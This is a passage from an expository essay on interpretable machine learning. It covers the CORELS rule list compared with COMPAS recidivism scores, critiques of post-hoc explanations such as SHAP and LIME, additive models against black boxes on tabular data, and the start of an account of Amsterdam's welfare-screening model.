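3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The fourth line is the default, so researchers count this as a three-rule list. The list is interpretable by any of the definitions above, since a judge could memorise it.

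The comparison covered 6,907 people with complete records. The outcome was a new criminal charge within two years of the COMPAS assessment, which 46 per cent of them faced. Angelino and colleagues divided the people into ten groups and tested CORELS on each group after training it on the other nine. Its rule lists were right for 66.5 per cent of people on average. COMPAS was right for 66.0 per cent, if a score of 5 or more counts as predicting a new charge. The results varied by nearly two percentage points from group to group, so the half-point difference is not evidence that CORELS is more accurate. Neither model is very accurate, since predicting no new charge for everybody would be right about 54 per cent of the time.

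CORELS had an advantage in the comparison because it learned from Broward County's data and COMPAS did not. The comparison also reduces COMPAS's ten-point scale to a yes or no. Equivant's response concerned a different alternative, a two-question scale, which the company suspected had been developed and tested on the same people. Angelino and colleagues avoided that mistake, but all their test cases came from one county, and their rule list could do worse elsewhere. Equivant also took the two-question scale's similar accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS works. That may be right, but similar accuracy gives a court no reason to prefer the secret score. Rudin disputes the common belief that accuracy generally requires complexity, and the comparison of additive models tests that belief on more data.

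### How CORELS proves its list is the best

CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

$$R=\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda K$$

where $K$ is the number of rules. With $\lambda=0.005$, as in the Broward lists, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than half a percentage point.

The algorithm had about 122 possible conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". These can form about 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and 211 million of four, so checking every list quickly becomes impractical. CORELS avoids this by using branch and bound. It builds lists one rule at a time, and once a rule classifies a person, later rules cannot change that prediction. Adding rules therefore cannot correct earlier mistakes, and it increases the penalty for length.

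Suppose the best complete list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5 per cent of the training cases, so that $R=0.335+0.015=0.35$. CORELS then considers a list whose first two rules misclassify 35 per cent of all cases. Every list that begins with those two rules has an $R$ of at least $0.35+0.01=0.36$, so the algorithm can discard them all without examining them. It also discards any rule that applies to fewer than a fraction $\lambda$ of the training cases, here about 31 people, and keeps only the best ordering of each set of rules. Once it has examined or discarded every possible list, it has proved that none has a lower $R$ than the best one it found. According to Rudin, this took under a minute for the Broward data.

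This is a very strong form of algorithmic transparency, because the search has a known goal and a proof that it was reached. However, the proof assumes the analysts' design choices and covers only the training data, the chosen $\lambda$ and the available conditions. Angelino and colleagues replaced ProPublica's three age bands with five, which are narrower for young people, and no proof shows that these bands are the best. They also print a version of the list in which the second rule covers ages 21 to 23, which the five bands could not have produced.

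Northpointe objected that a branch-and-bound algorithm is not simple or interpretable. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, replied that only the complexity of the finished model matters. This seems right for a defendant, who needs to understand the rules, not the search that found them. Rudin, Wang and Coker don't recommend that courts use the rule list. They value it because people can criticise it. For example, anyone can see that the first rule flags every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no criminal record.

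### Why a perfect match can mislead

If COMPAS can't be read, one option is to fit a surrogate model to its scores, but Rudin objects to this mainly on grounds of fidelity. Nobody would need the original model if a surrogate reproduced it completely. If the surrogate agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and a user usually can't tell which cases those are.

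She adds that a surrogate can match the original's outputs while using different features. Suppose a black box computes $2x_1$, and a second feature, $x_2$, equals $x_1$ in all the available data. A surrogate that computes $2x_2$ has perfect fidelity on that data, but it misdescribes the mechanism, since the black box ignores $x_2$. If a new case has $x_1=4$ and $x_2=1$, the black box gives 8 and the surrogate gives 2.

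An analyst can't find the mistake by collecting more data of the same kind, because $x_1+x_2$ and infinitely many other formulas fit that data equally well. An analyst who can run the black box could find it by setting the two features to different values from each other. People who have only a list of past COMPAS scores can't do this, so the secrecy of COMPAS makes the fidelity problem much worse.

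Rudin's conclusion that explanations "must be wrong" is too strong if it covers every kind of post-hoc explanation. The statement "this model ignores $x_2$", for example, can be true and informative even though it could not replace the model. Her argument is strongest against surrogate models that people treat as descriptions of how the original model works.

### ProPublica's regression

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS for bias against certain groups. One test was a logistic regression that predicted whether a person received a medium or high score. The inputs included race, sex, age, the number of prior offences, the type of charge, and whether the person went on to reoffend. ProPublica reported that, after adjusting for the other inputs, black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score.

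*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reprints the regression's coefficients, which make this figure easier to interpret. For a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and doesn't reoffend, the regression gives about an 18 per cent chance of a medium or high score. The chance for an otherwise identical black man is about 26 per cent, which is 1.45 times as high.

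Rudin treats the regression as a surrogate that ProPublica mistook for the mechanism. The published formula has no term for race. Race could still help predict the scores because it is correlated with inputs COMPAS does use, just as $x_2$ was with $x_1$. Age is one possible link, since the median age at assessment in Broward County was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age bands, so it treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. If COMPAS gives the younger person a higher score, and black defendants within the band tend to be younger, the regression will attribute some of the effect of age to race.

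ProPublica had already answered similar criticism from the company in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*. It explained that it was looking for a relationship between race and high scores after controlling for other factors, and that it found a gap those factors couldn't explain. This is a claim about a pattern in the scores, which can be true even if COMPAS never uses race. Rudin suggests calling such findings "trends" or "summary statistics" instead of explanations, so her fidelity argument doesn't refute ProPublica's claim in this form. The problem with the age bands still weakens the claim somewhat, because a regression that controls poorly for age can't rule out age as an explanation for the gap.

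The company, equivant, disagreed more broadly, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by the criminologists Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, also concludes that ProPublica used faulty statistics and failed to show that COMPAS itself is biased. Much of the wider dispute was about competing measures of fairness, which come up again with Amsterdam's welfare model.

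### Reconstructing the effect of age

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover the effect of age without fitting a surrogate to the whole score. According to the guide, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score. The lowest possible raw score at any age should therefore belong to people who have zero on every subscale and were first arrested at that age. Because their scores depend only on age, the lowest scores at each age would form a straight line with a slope of $-(w_1+w_2)$ if the published formula were correct.

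The lowest scores in the data form a curve that is steep for young people and flattens with age. Rudin and colleagues approximated it with straight pieces:

| Score | Age range | Fall in raw score per year of age |
|---|---|---|
| General | Up to 33 | 0.056 |
| General | 33 to 50 | 0.033 |
| General | Over 50 | 0.021 |
| Violent | Up to 22 | 0.205 |
| Violent | 22 to 35 | 0.070 |
| Violent | 35 to 48 | 0.040 |
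| Violent | Over 48 | 0.026 |

They fitted the general curve to 100 people and the violent curve to 92. The general curve falls by about 0.87 points across ProPublica's middle age band, from 25 to 45, and the regression did not account for any of that drop.

The method depends on assumptions that Rudin and colleagues could only partly check. For most ages, the data must include someone with the lowest possible value on every subscale. Their data included all four items for criminal involvement, eight of the nine for violence and three of the five for noncompliance, but none of the 22 on work, education and drug use. They also had to assume that the score is the sum of its terms and that no subscale can lower it.

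The missing items on work and education, such as whether the person has a high school diploma, a job or a trade, could have made the curve steeper at young ages even if the true formula were a straight line. Few 18-year-olds have all three, so even the lowest-scoring teenagers may have had points added to their scores. Rudin and colleagues consider such hidden contributions unlikely, because the curve is smooth and several people of the same age often share exactly the same lowest score. They also checked that the larger number of young people in the data had not caused the bend, by taking at most 150 people of each age.

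The strongest support came from Northpointe, which came close to conceding that its published formula is incomplete but didn't confirm the reconstructed curve. Jackson and Mendoza, replying for the company, called the guide's formula an informal description and wrote that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this to mean that the real model probably transforms age.

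Rudin and colleagues looked for an effect of race by subtracting the age curve from each score and predicting the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Including race improved the predictions very little. With their most accurate method, it reduced the typical error for the general score from 0.521 points to 0.506. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for.

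This conclusion is reasonable, but the fidelity argument applies here too. A surrogate that predicts well without race doesn't prove that COMPAS uses neither race nor proxies for it. Including race reduced the error slightly for both scores and all four prediction methods, perhaps because race is correlated with the missing answers about work and education. Criminal history was surprisingly poor at predicting the remainder of the scores. Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, but Northpointe pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests. A somewhat clearer pattern appeared when the researchers switched to arrests.

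### Mistakes on the form

Rudin has a further objection to COMPAS, which is that long questionnaires invite mistakes. If a form has 130 items and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of an error, the probability of at least one error is

$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 0.73$$

About 73 per cent of forms would therefore contain at least one error. The 1 per cent rate is hypothetical. Rudin and colleagues exaggerate when they suggest that such a rate could put multiple errors on almost every form. With 137 items, about 40 per cent of forms would have two or more.

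Most of these errors would be in items that don't affect the violent score. That score uses 26 questionnaire items, and by the same calculation 23 per cent of forms would contain an error in at least one of them. The rule list needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences, so about 3 per cent of its forms would contain an error. If only the violent score matters, the shorter form still has a clear advantage, but a much smaller one than the 73 per cent figure suggests.

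Data-entry errors can also affect simple models. Rudin and colleagues describe a case in California where someone entered a defendant's criminal history incorrectly into a simple scoring system. The court released the man before trial, and he killed a bystander. A short rule list has few inputs, so each one matters more. If a clerk records three prior offences instead of four for a 30-year-old, the prediction changes from a new charge to no new charge.

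A person needs to know the COMPAS formula to tell whether an error affected a score. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was refused parole, found a mistake on his COMPAS form only after the decision. He couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal histories and very low scores, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had the lowest possible violence score. This could be a data error, but they couldn't be sure without the formula.

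### Secrecy and complexity

COMPAS is a black box mainly because it is secret. Rudin notes that experts designed it without any standard machine learning algorithm, and that it would be interpretable if its maker, Northpointe, published it. According to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe described it as a logistic regression with a few transformed variables. Many credit scorecards are the same kind of model, but a defendant who can't see the weights is no better off than if COMPAS were a huge neural network.

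Secrecy and complexity have different remedies. Publishing a complicated model ends the secrecy but makes the model no easier to follow, and a simpler model helps only the people who are allowed to see it. COMPAS is therefore a better argument for disclosure than for simple models. If the formula had been public, ProPublica would not have needed a regression to find out whether race was an input, and Rodríguez could have recalculated his score. The case for simplicity depends more on the rule list, which matched COMPAS with far fewer questions.

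Northpointe made a similar distinction in its reply, and accused its critics of confusing complexity with secrecy. It also said that every agency using COMPAS has full access to the variables, logic and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues answered that the person being scored does not. In *Loomis* (2016), a defendant challenged the use of COMPAS at sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the practice, but required a written warning that the company had invoked proprietary rights to prevent disclosure of how it weighs the factors. The court stressed that judges may disregard the score, but the legal scholar Brandon Garrett observed that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does.

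This makes the score hard to use even for a careful judge. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current charge is, so the judge has to weigh that separately. A judge who knew how many points a prior arrest added could decide how much weight to give other facts, such as progress in a drug treatment programme. With only a total from 1 to 10, the judge has to guess. Rudin goes further than disclosure and proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

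In 2020 Rudin and colleagues reported that Northpointe was trying to patent its model, which would make it public while still protecting it from competitors. Severson's 2026 draft study of a New Mexico jail, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, describes COMPAS as one of the most widely adopted tools of its kind, used in hundreds of jurisdictions. The jail's staff use it to decide how securely to house people who are still in custody after booking. They overruled its recommendation in about 4.8 per cent of cases between 2021 and 2024. Severson writes that the weights are still proprietary, but cites Rudin and colleagues' 2020 article for this.

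## Additive models compared with explained black boxes on tabular data

The three-rule list matched COMPAS, but only on one county's records, and it ignored most of the differences between people. An additive model can use far more detail and still be readable, because it gives each feature its own curve and adds the results. The main alternative is to train a black box and explain its predictions afterwards. Researchers have compared the two approaches mostly on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a feature, as in a bank's loan records.

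### How an additive model learns its curves

An additive model has the form

$$g(\hat{y})=c+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_p(x_p)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, $c$ is a constant and each function $f_j$ depends on a single feature. The link function $g$ puts the prediction on a scale where adding makes sense. For a yes-or-no outcome this is usually the log-odds, which can take any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1. The bank's scorecard is a very crude additive model, in which the curve for debts is a single step at 40 per cent of income. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) notes that analysts usually divide each continuous feature into bins and give every bin its own value, so each curve is a staircase that anyone can plot.

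The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that builds its curves from thousands of tiny decision trees. Suppose the bank uses one to predict its loss on each borrower. Training starts by predicting the average loss, say 500 dollars, for everyone. The computer then fits a small tree to the errors using one feature alone, such as late payments. If borrowers with two or more late payments cost the bank 300 dollars more than predicted, the computer adds a small fraction of this, perhaps 3 dollars, to that part of the late-payments curve. It recalculates the errors, does the same for the next feature, and cycles through all the features thousands of times. Because every step is tiny, an effect shared by two features isn't attributed entirely to the first.

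Some effects depend on two features at once. For example, a late payment may matter more if the borrower also has heavy debts. An EBM can therefore add a limited number of feature pairs, each with its own two-way table, after fitting the single-feature curves. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) describes the usual selection procedure, FAST, which ranks pairs by how much they would reduce the remaining error. The software then merges all the trees for each feature into one lookup table, so making a prediction means looking up one value for each feature or pair and adding them. Amsterdam used an EBM to screen welfare applications.

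An EBM is decomposable in Lipton's sense, and its explanation of a prediction is exact because it shows the same terms the model adds up to make that prediction. But the whole model is hard for a person to simulate. Krishnamoorthy counted an average of 2,278 active table cells per EBM on 24 real datasets, so in practice people read the plotted curves instead of the cells.

### LIME and the Shapley value

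Gradient-boosted trees, a standard black box for tabular data, also learn by correcting errors in small steps. However, each tree can use several features, so no feature has its own curve. An analyst needs a post-hoc method to see how the features affect the predictions.

LIME explains one prediction at a time. It creates many altered copies of the case, runs the black box on each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a linear model to the black box's outputs and uses that model's slopes as the explanation.

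The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in the set $S$ have their actual values and the others have baseline values. With $p$ features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

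$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of features that leaves out $j$. The bracket is the change in output when $j$ is added to $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. If the features switch from baseline to actual values in a random order, $\phi_j$ is the average change in output when $j$ switches. The $\phi_j$ values always add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so SHAP, the popular method based on this formula, relies on estimates or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

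The function $f=x_1+x_1x_2$ equals 2 at the point (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). If $x_1$ changes from 0 to 1 first, it adds 1 to the output, and $x_2$ then adds another 1. If $x_2$ changes first, it adds 0, and $x_1$ then adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 for $x_1$ and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for $x_2$.

The function $1.5x_1+0.5x_2$ has the same Shapley values at this point, although its features don't interact. Suppose $x_1$ stands for heavy debts, $x_2$ for a recent late payment and $f$ for a risk score. An applicant who sees the values 1.5 and 0.5 might expect the score to fall by 1.5 if she pays off her debts. It would fall by 2, because the late payment raises the score only when debts are heavy.

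An analyst who has explanations for many applicants could detect the interaction, because the value for heavy debts drops from 1.5 to 1 among applicants with no late payment. The applicant could not, because she has only her own explanation. An EBM would show the interaction in a separate table if it had selected the pair. LIME gives different numbers because it measures how the output changes near the case rather than its distance from a baseline. If LIME's altered copies spread evenly around (1, 1), the slopes are 2 and 1.

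### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

A good explanation of a model should contain enough information for someone to reconstruct the model's predictions. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned this idea into a test. They trained four families of black box (random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines) on 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs. They explained each model with LIME, SHAP and two methods that produce a curve for each feature. A partial dependence plot (PDP) sets the feature to a given value in every case and averages the model's predictions. Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the changes in prediction as the feature moves through narrow intervals, using only the cases that lie in each interval.

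SHAP and LIME produce numbers for single cases, so Selbæk and Hammer sorted the cases into 20 bins by feature value and averaged the contributions in each bin. This gave them curves for all four methods. They added up the curves for each new case, fitting only the overall level, and compared the totals with the black box's outputs. Their score was $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a predictor no better than the average output. To check that the score depended on what the explanation contained, they shuffled the values within each curve, and SHAP's score fell from 0.798 to −0.416.

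| Method | $R^2$ against the black box | $R^2$ after rescaling each curve | AUC against real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | 0.845 |

Whether PDP or SHAP ranks higher depends on whether the features are related. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up the PDP curves gives the best additive summary of a model. On the five synthetic designs with independent features, SHAP was slightly worse than PDP every time, by 0.005 on average. On the real datasets, where features are dependent, SHAP beat PDP on 12 of 13, by an average of 0.096. Dependence hurts PDP because setting one feature to the same value in every case creates combinations that rarely occur, such as a borrower with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. The model has learned little about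 such people, and its predictions for them distort the curve.

Most of SHAP's lead seems to come from scale. When Selbæk and Hammer multiplied each curve by a fitted number, SHAP's lead over PDP shrank to 0.018, so the PDP curves must have had roughly the right shapes but the wrong heights. LIME improved even more, because its local models systematically shrink their slopes.

Even the best additive summary of a model can miss much of its variance. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the best additive summary of $x_1+x_1x_2$ is $x_1$, which accounts for half the variance. The other half comes entirely from the interaction, so choosing between PDP, ALE and SHAP cannot recover it.

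Selbæk and Hammer also compared the reconstructed predictors with the actual outcomes, using AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The black boxes averaged 0.917, an additive model with smooth curves trained directly on the outcomes 0.900, the SHAP-derived predictor 0.895 and a plain linear model 0.883. AUC applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, so these figures can cover only the eight classification datasets, the largest of which has 5,404 rows. The 0.917 is also an average over four model families, so choosing the best family for each dataset would give an equal or higher figure.

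Selbæk and Hammer think these results count somewhat against Rudin's position, since a bank that explains a black box keeps the black box's higher accuracy and loses little of what an additive model would have shown. This reading seems to overrate the explanations. The bank would choose the black box for the extra 0.017, which Selbæk and Hammer attribute to interactions, but the explanations leave out interactions. They describe only what an additive model could have shown with exact curves. The additive model in the comparison also had no pairwise terms, so an EBM might have closed some of the gap.

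The test has other limits, several of which Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge. It can't measure whether anyone understands an explanation, and an explanation that spread its information over forty features could score well and still be useless to a loan officer. Averaging SHAP values into curves also removes differences between individuals, so the test doesn't check the explanation a particular applicant would receive. Selbæk and Hammer left out one dataset because the PDP reconstruction of a support vector machine failed so badly there that it dominated the averages. The published averages therefore don't show how badly an explanation can fail on a single model.

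Some other quality measures are much worse. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, two established measures, complexity and sparseness, ranked the original above the damaged version only about a third of the time. Both give higher scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, and random noise can increase that concentration.

### Whether accuracy requires a black box

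Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off. Her claim mainly concerns data with meaningful features, where she says complex and simple models often perform about equally well. She criticises a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows a smooth trade-off but has no data behind it. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and correcting the data led to significant improvements. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites similar findings by Hand, from more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones.

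Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. They first released the study in 2024, before the newest competing models existed.

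More recently, Krishnamoorthy compared EBMs with two leading implementations of gradient-boosted trees, LightGBM and XGBoost, and with three much smaller models. One of these, RuleFit, extracts rules from trees and combines them in a linear model. The other two are versions of his own method, IAIML, which limits the number of components and looks for pairs of features that are informative together.

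| Model | Mean AUC, 24 real datasets | Mean AUC, 16 synthetic datasets | Components, real datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 0.9295 | 3,051 |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 0.9350 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 0.9301 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 0.9289 | 133 |
| IAIML-R | 0.9002 | 0.9259 | 140 |
| IAIML-A | 0.8980 | 0.9151 | 134 |

On the real datasets, the EBM was only 0.0014 behind LightGBM and level with XGBoost. This is good evidence for Rudin's view, though the EBM was no smaller than XGBoost. Its components are easier to read, however, because its cells join up into curves, while one leaf of a boosted tree means little without the others. Models with fewer than 150 components lost about 0.01 in AUC, a small but noticeable drop.

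On a synthetic dataset with two informative pairs among 100 features, the EBM scored 0.956, just below IAIML-A's 0.960 and well above XGBoost's 0.881. Krishnamoorthy had suspected that EBMs would miss pairs whose features aren't predictive individually, because FAST searches for pairs only after fitting the single-feature curves, but this weakness had little effect here. When the outcome depended on combinations of three features, all six models performed close to chance.

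An EBM is not always the best interpretable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, without any black boxes. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, generally did best when the outcome was a number. For yes-or-no outcomes there was no stable ranking, and measurable properties of the data didn't reliably predict which method would do best. An analyst who wants an interpretable classifier therefore has to try several, and can easily give up too early and conclude that accuracy requires a black box.

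The strongest recent evidence for a trade-off comes from tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of synthetic datasets. The user gives the network a table of past cases and a new case, and it predicts the new case's outcome in one pass without further training. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, found that these models and other deep learning methods matched or beat boosted trees on small and medium-sized data. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report by the model's makers, says that a single pass of the model outperformed every other model on that benchmark, including tuned combinations of models. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its successor leads it by 136 rating points on one leaderboard and 505 on another.

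The ratings use the Elo system from chess, which reflects how often one model beats another but not by how much. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a secondary listing, puts EBMs about 160 points below LightGBM on TabArena. A gap of that size means LightGBM wins about 72 per cent of their comparisons, which is compatible with the tiny difference in AUC that Krishnamoorthy measured. A bank would need to know how many more defaults the better model catches, which Elo doesn't measure.

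Direct comparisons of scores are less one-sided. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost over 49 classification datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on four medical datasets and lower on four others. It trailed by the most on two sets of intensive care records, by 0.027 and 0.033.

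Tabular foundation models are also very hard to understand. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) notes that researchers know very little about how they calculate their predictions. To make them easier to interpret, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the final layer so that every prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. Accuracy on 55 datasets stayed on a par with similar models. A loan officer could then see which past borrowers counted most, but the network would still determine which borrowers count as similar. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a network that produces approximate Shapley values along with its predictions, in 0.06 seconds instead of 610. The speed is useful, but the Shapley values still hide interactions between features.

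Rudin's claim holds up well against boosted trees, the standard when she made it. It looks weaker against foundation models on small datasets, where readable models are probably somewhat less accurate. Her experience with the electrical grid is still relevant, though, because these benchmarks all fix the data in advance, so they don't measure the benefit of readable curves that lead an analyst to discover that a column is wrong.

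### Many models that are equally good

A theoretical argument for expecting accurate simple models starts from the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The statistician Leo Breiman noted that many different models can predict about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all the models in a family $\mathcal{F}$ whose error is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible:

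$$\{f\in\mathcal{F}: L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

Here $L$ is the average error and $f^*$ is the best model. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) extends the definition to several performance measures, so that a model has to be nearly the best on each. In Broward County, a margin of one percentage point would put COMPAS and the three-rule list in the same set if the family of models included both.

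In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin argues that when outcomes are noisy, many models come close to the best achievable error. These models form the Rashomon set. If the set includes a large enough region of possible functions, it is likely to contain a simple one, because simpler functions can often approximate complex ones. An analyst who searches for it should therefore find a simple model that is almost as accurate as the best complex one.

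This makes sense for loan repayment and reoffending, which depend on many unrecorded events. Rudin accepts that the effect may be weaker when there is little noise. "Simple" also has a technical meaning here. A polynomial of lower degree counts as simpler, for example, but a loan officer may still be unable to read it.

According to *VAR* (2025), researchers can now list the complete Rashomon set for decision trees and additive models. The bank could therefore choose among equally accurate models instead of accepting whichever one its software finds first. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) reports that some additive models in the same set use a few features with complicated curves, while others use more features with simpler ones. The bank could choose a model in which the predicted risk never falls as late payments increase.

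The same variety makes it risky to treat any explanation as a description of the world. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula. Each score starts at 850 points and gains 2.5 for each unit of credit history. It loses 15 for each inquiry, 4 for each delinquency and up to 100 for utilisation, the share of available credit in use.

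Li then trained several kinds of black-box model, all with low error, and compared their average SHAP values with the true ones. In the formula, utilisation matters slightly more than delinquencies, with average contributions of 25 and 24 points. The SHAP values for a support vector machine and one of the neural networks reversed this order, with the network's averaging 22.6 for utilisation and 25.4 for delinquencies.

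SHAP may have described each model correctly, although Li presents the differing results as a failure of explanation. The models differ, so their explanations should too. It would be a mistake to conclude from one explanation that delinquencies matter more in the real formula. Interpretable models have the same problem. An EBM's curves describe that EBM exactly, but another EBM with the same accuracy might have different curves.

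### What people do with a readable model

None of these comparisons involved anyone using a model to make a decision. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a linear regression that added, among other things, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

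The first experiment had 1,250 participants, randomly divided into five groups of about 250. Two groups saw a model with two features and two saw one with eight. Within each pair, one group saw the model's coefficients and the other saw a black box. The fifth group had no model. Every version made the same predictions, so any difference between the four groups with a model came from how the experimenters presented it. For each of 12 apartments, participants in these four groups guessed the model's prediction, then saw it and estimated the price themselves.

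People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions (p < 0.001). *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* also found that the kind of model affects how well people can simulate it. But people who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box followed theirs (p = 0.5). On ordinary apartments, most people would have done better, on average, to copy the model's price than to adjust it.

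The model priced the last two apartments far too high because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented one of them, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's price for this apartment than people with a black box did (p = 0.003), so they corrected the error less. For the other apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups departed from the model's price by similar amounts.

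The later experiments help to explain this result:

- In the second, 750 new people saw prices divided by ten, in line with typical American homes. The main results were the same, so New York's unusual prices were not the cause.
- In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. Those who then saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting its errors.
- In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model, and half of them saw a warning about the unusual apartments. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the errors less (p < 0.001). With it, people corrected the errors more, and seeing the coefficients made no significant difference.

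Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients overloaded people with information and distracted them from the unusual number of bathrooms. They also considered whether guessing the model's price first had anchored people to a high figure. This anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment left out the guessing step and the effect still appeared among people who got no warning.

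The second experiment and the unwarned groups in the fourth are in effect replications with new participants, although the same team ran them with much the same apartments. The participants were online workers, most of whom earned $2.50 or less, and all four experiments used linear models. Loan officers who use the same model every day might learn to spot its mistakes, and an EBM's curves might distract people more or less than a list of coefficients does.

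In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients had the most trouble guessing the model's predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. This suggests that a model can be open to inspection and still be too long to help. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) describe an extreme case, a loan-default model that multiplies together powers of 42 features. The full equation is visible, but hardly anyone could use it. They turned it into a rule with seven features, and found on four financial datasets that removing the weakest features barely reduced predictive performance. Finance professionals and AI researchers rated simpler versions as more readable, though their preferences differed. The ratings don't show whether a simpler version would help them catch errors.

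The features have to be understandable too. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's "character" score is too low. The rule is short, but the applicant can't use it without knowing what the bank means by character.

Readable coefficients did help the experimenters in the apartment study. They saw that the model added $350,000 to its predicted price for each extra bathroom, and used this to design apartments that it would overprice. They add that this would have been harder with a black box. A bank might therefore benefit more from having an analyst study the whole model before it is used than from showing the coefficients to every loan officer.

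## Amsterdam's published and readable model for screening welfare applications

Amsterdam let outsiders study a readable model before using it to make decisions about anyone. The model, called Smart Check, was an explainable boosting machine with 15 features, so it scored every welfare application by adding up values from curves that anyone could plot. A score above 0.56 marked the application for investigation. Investigators could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

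Caseworkers previously chose which applications to investigate. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share finding errors. It began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits. The national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents.

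Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what happened when its journalists asked for records in January 2023. The city complied immediately. Over time, it disclosed:

- the code and several versions of the trained model
- technical documentation
- impact assessments, including one on data protection
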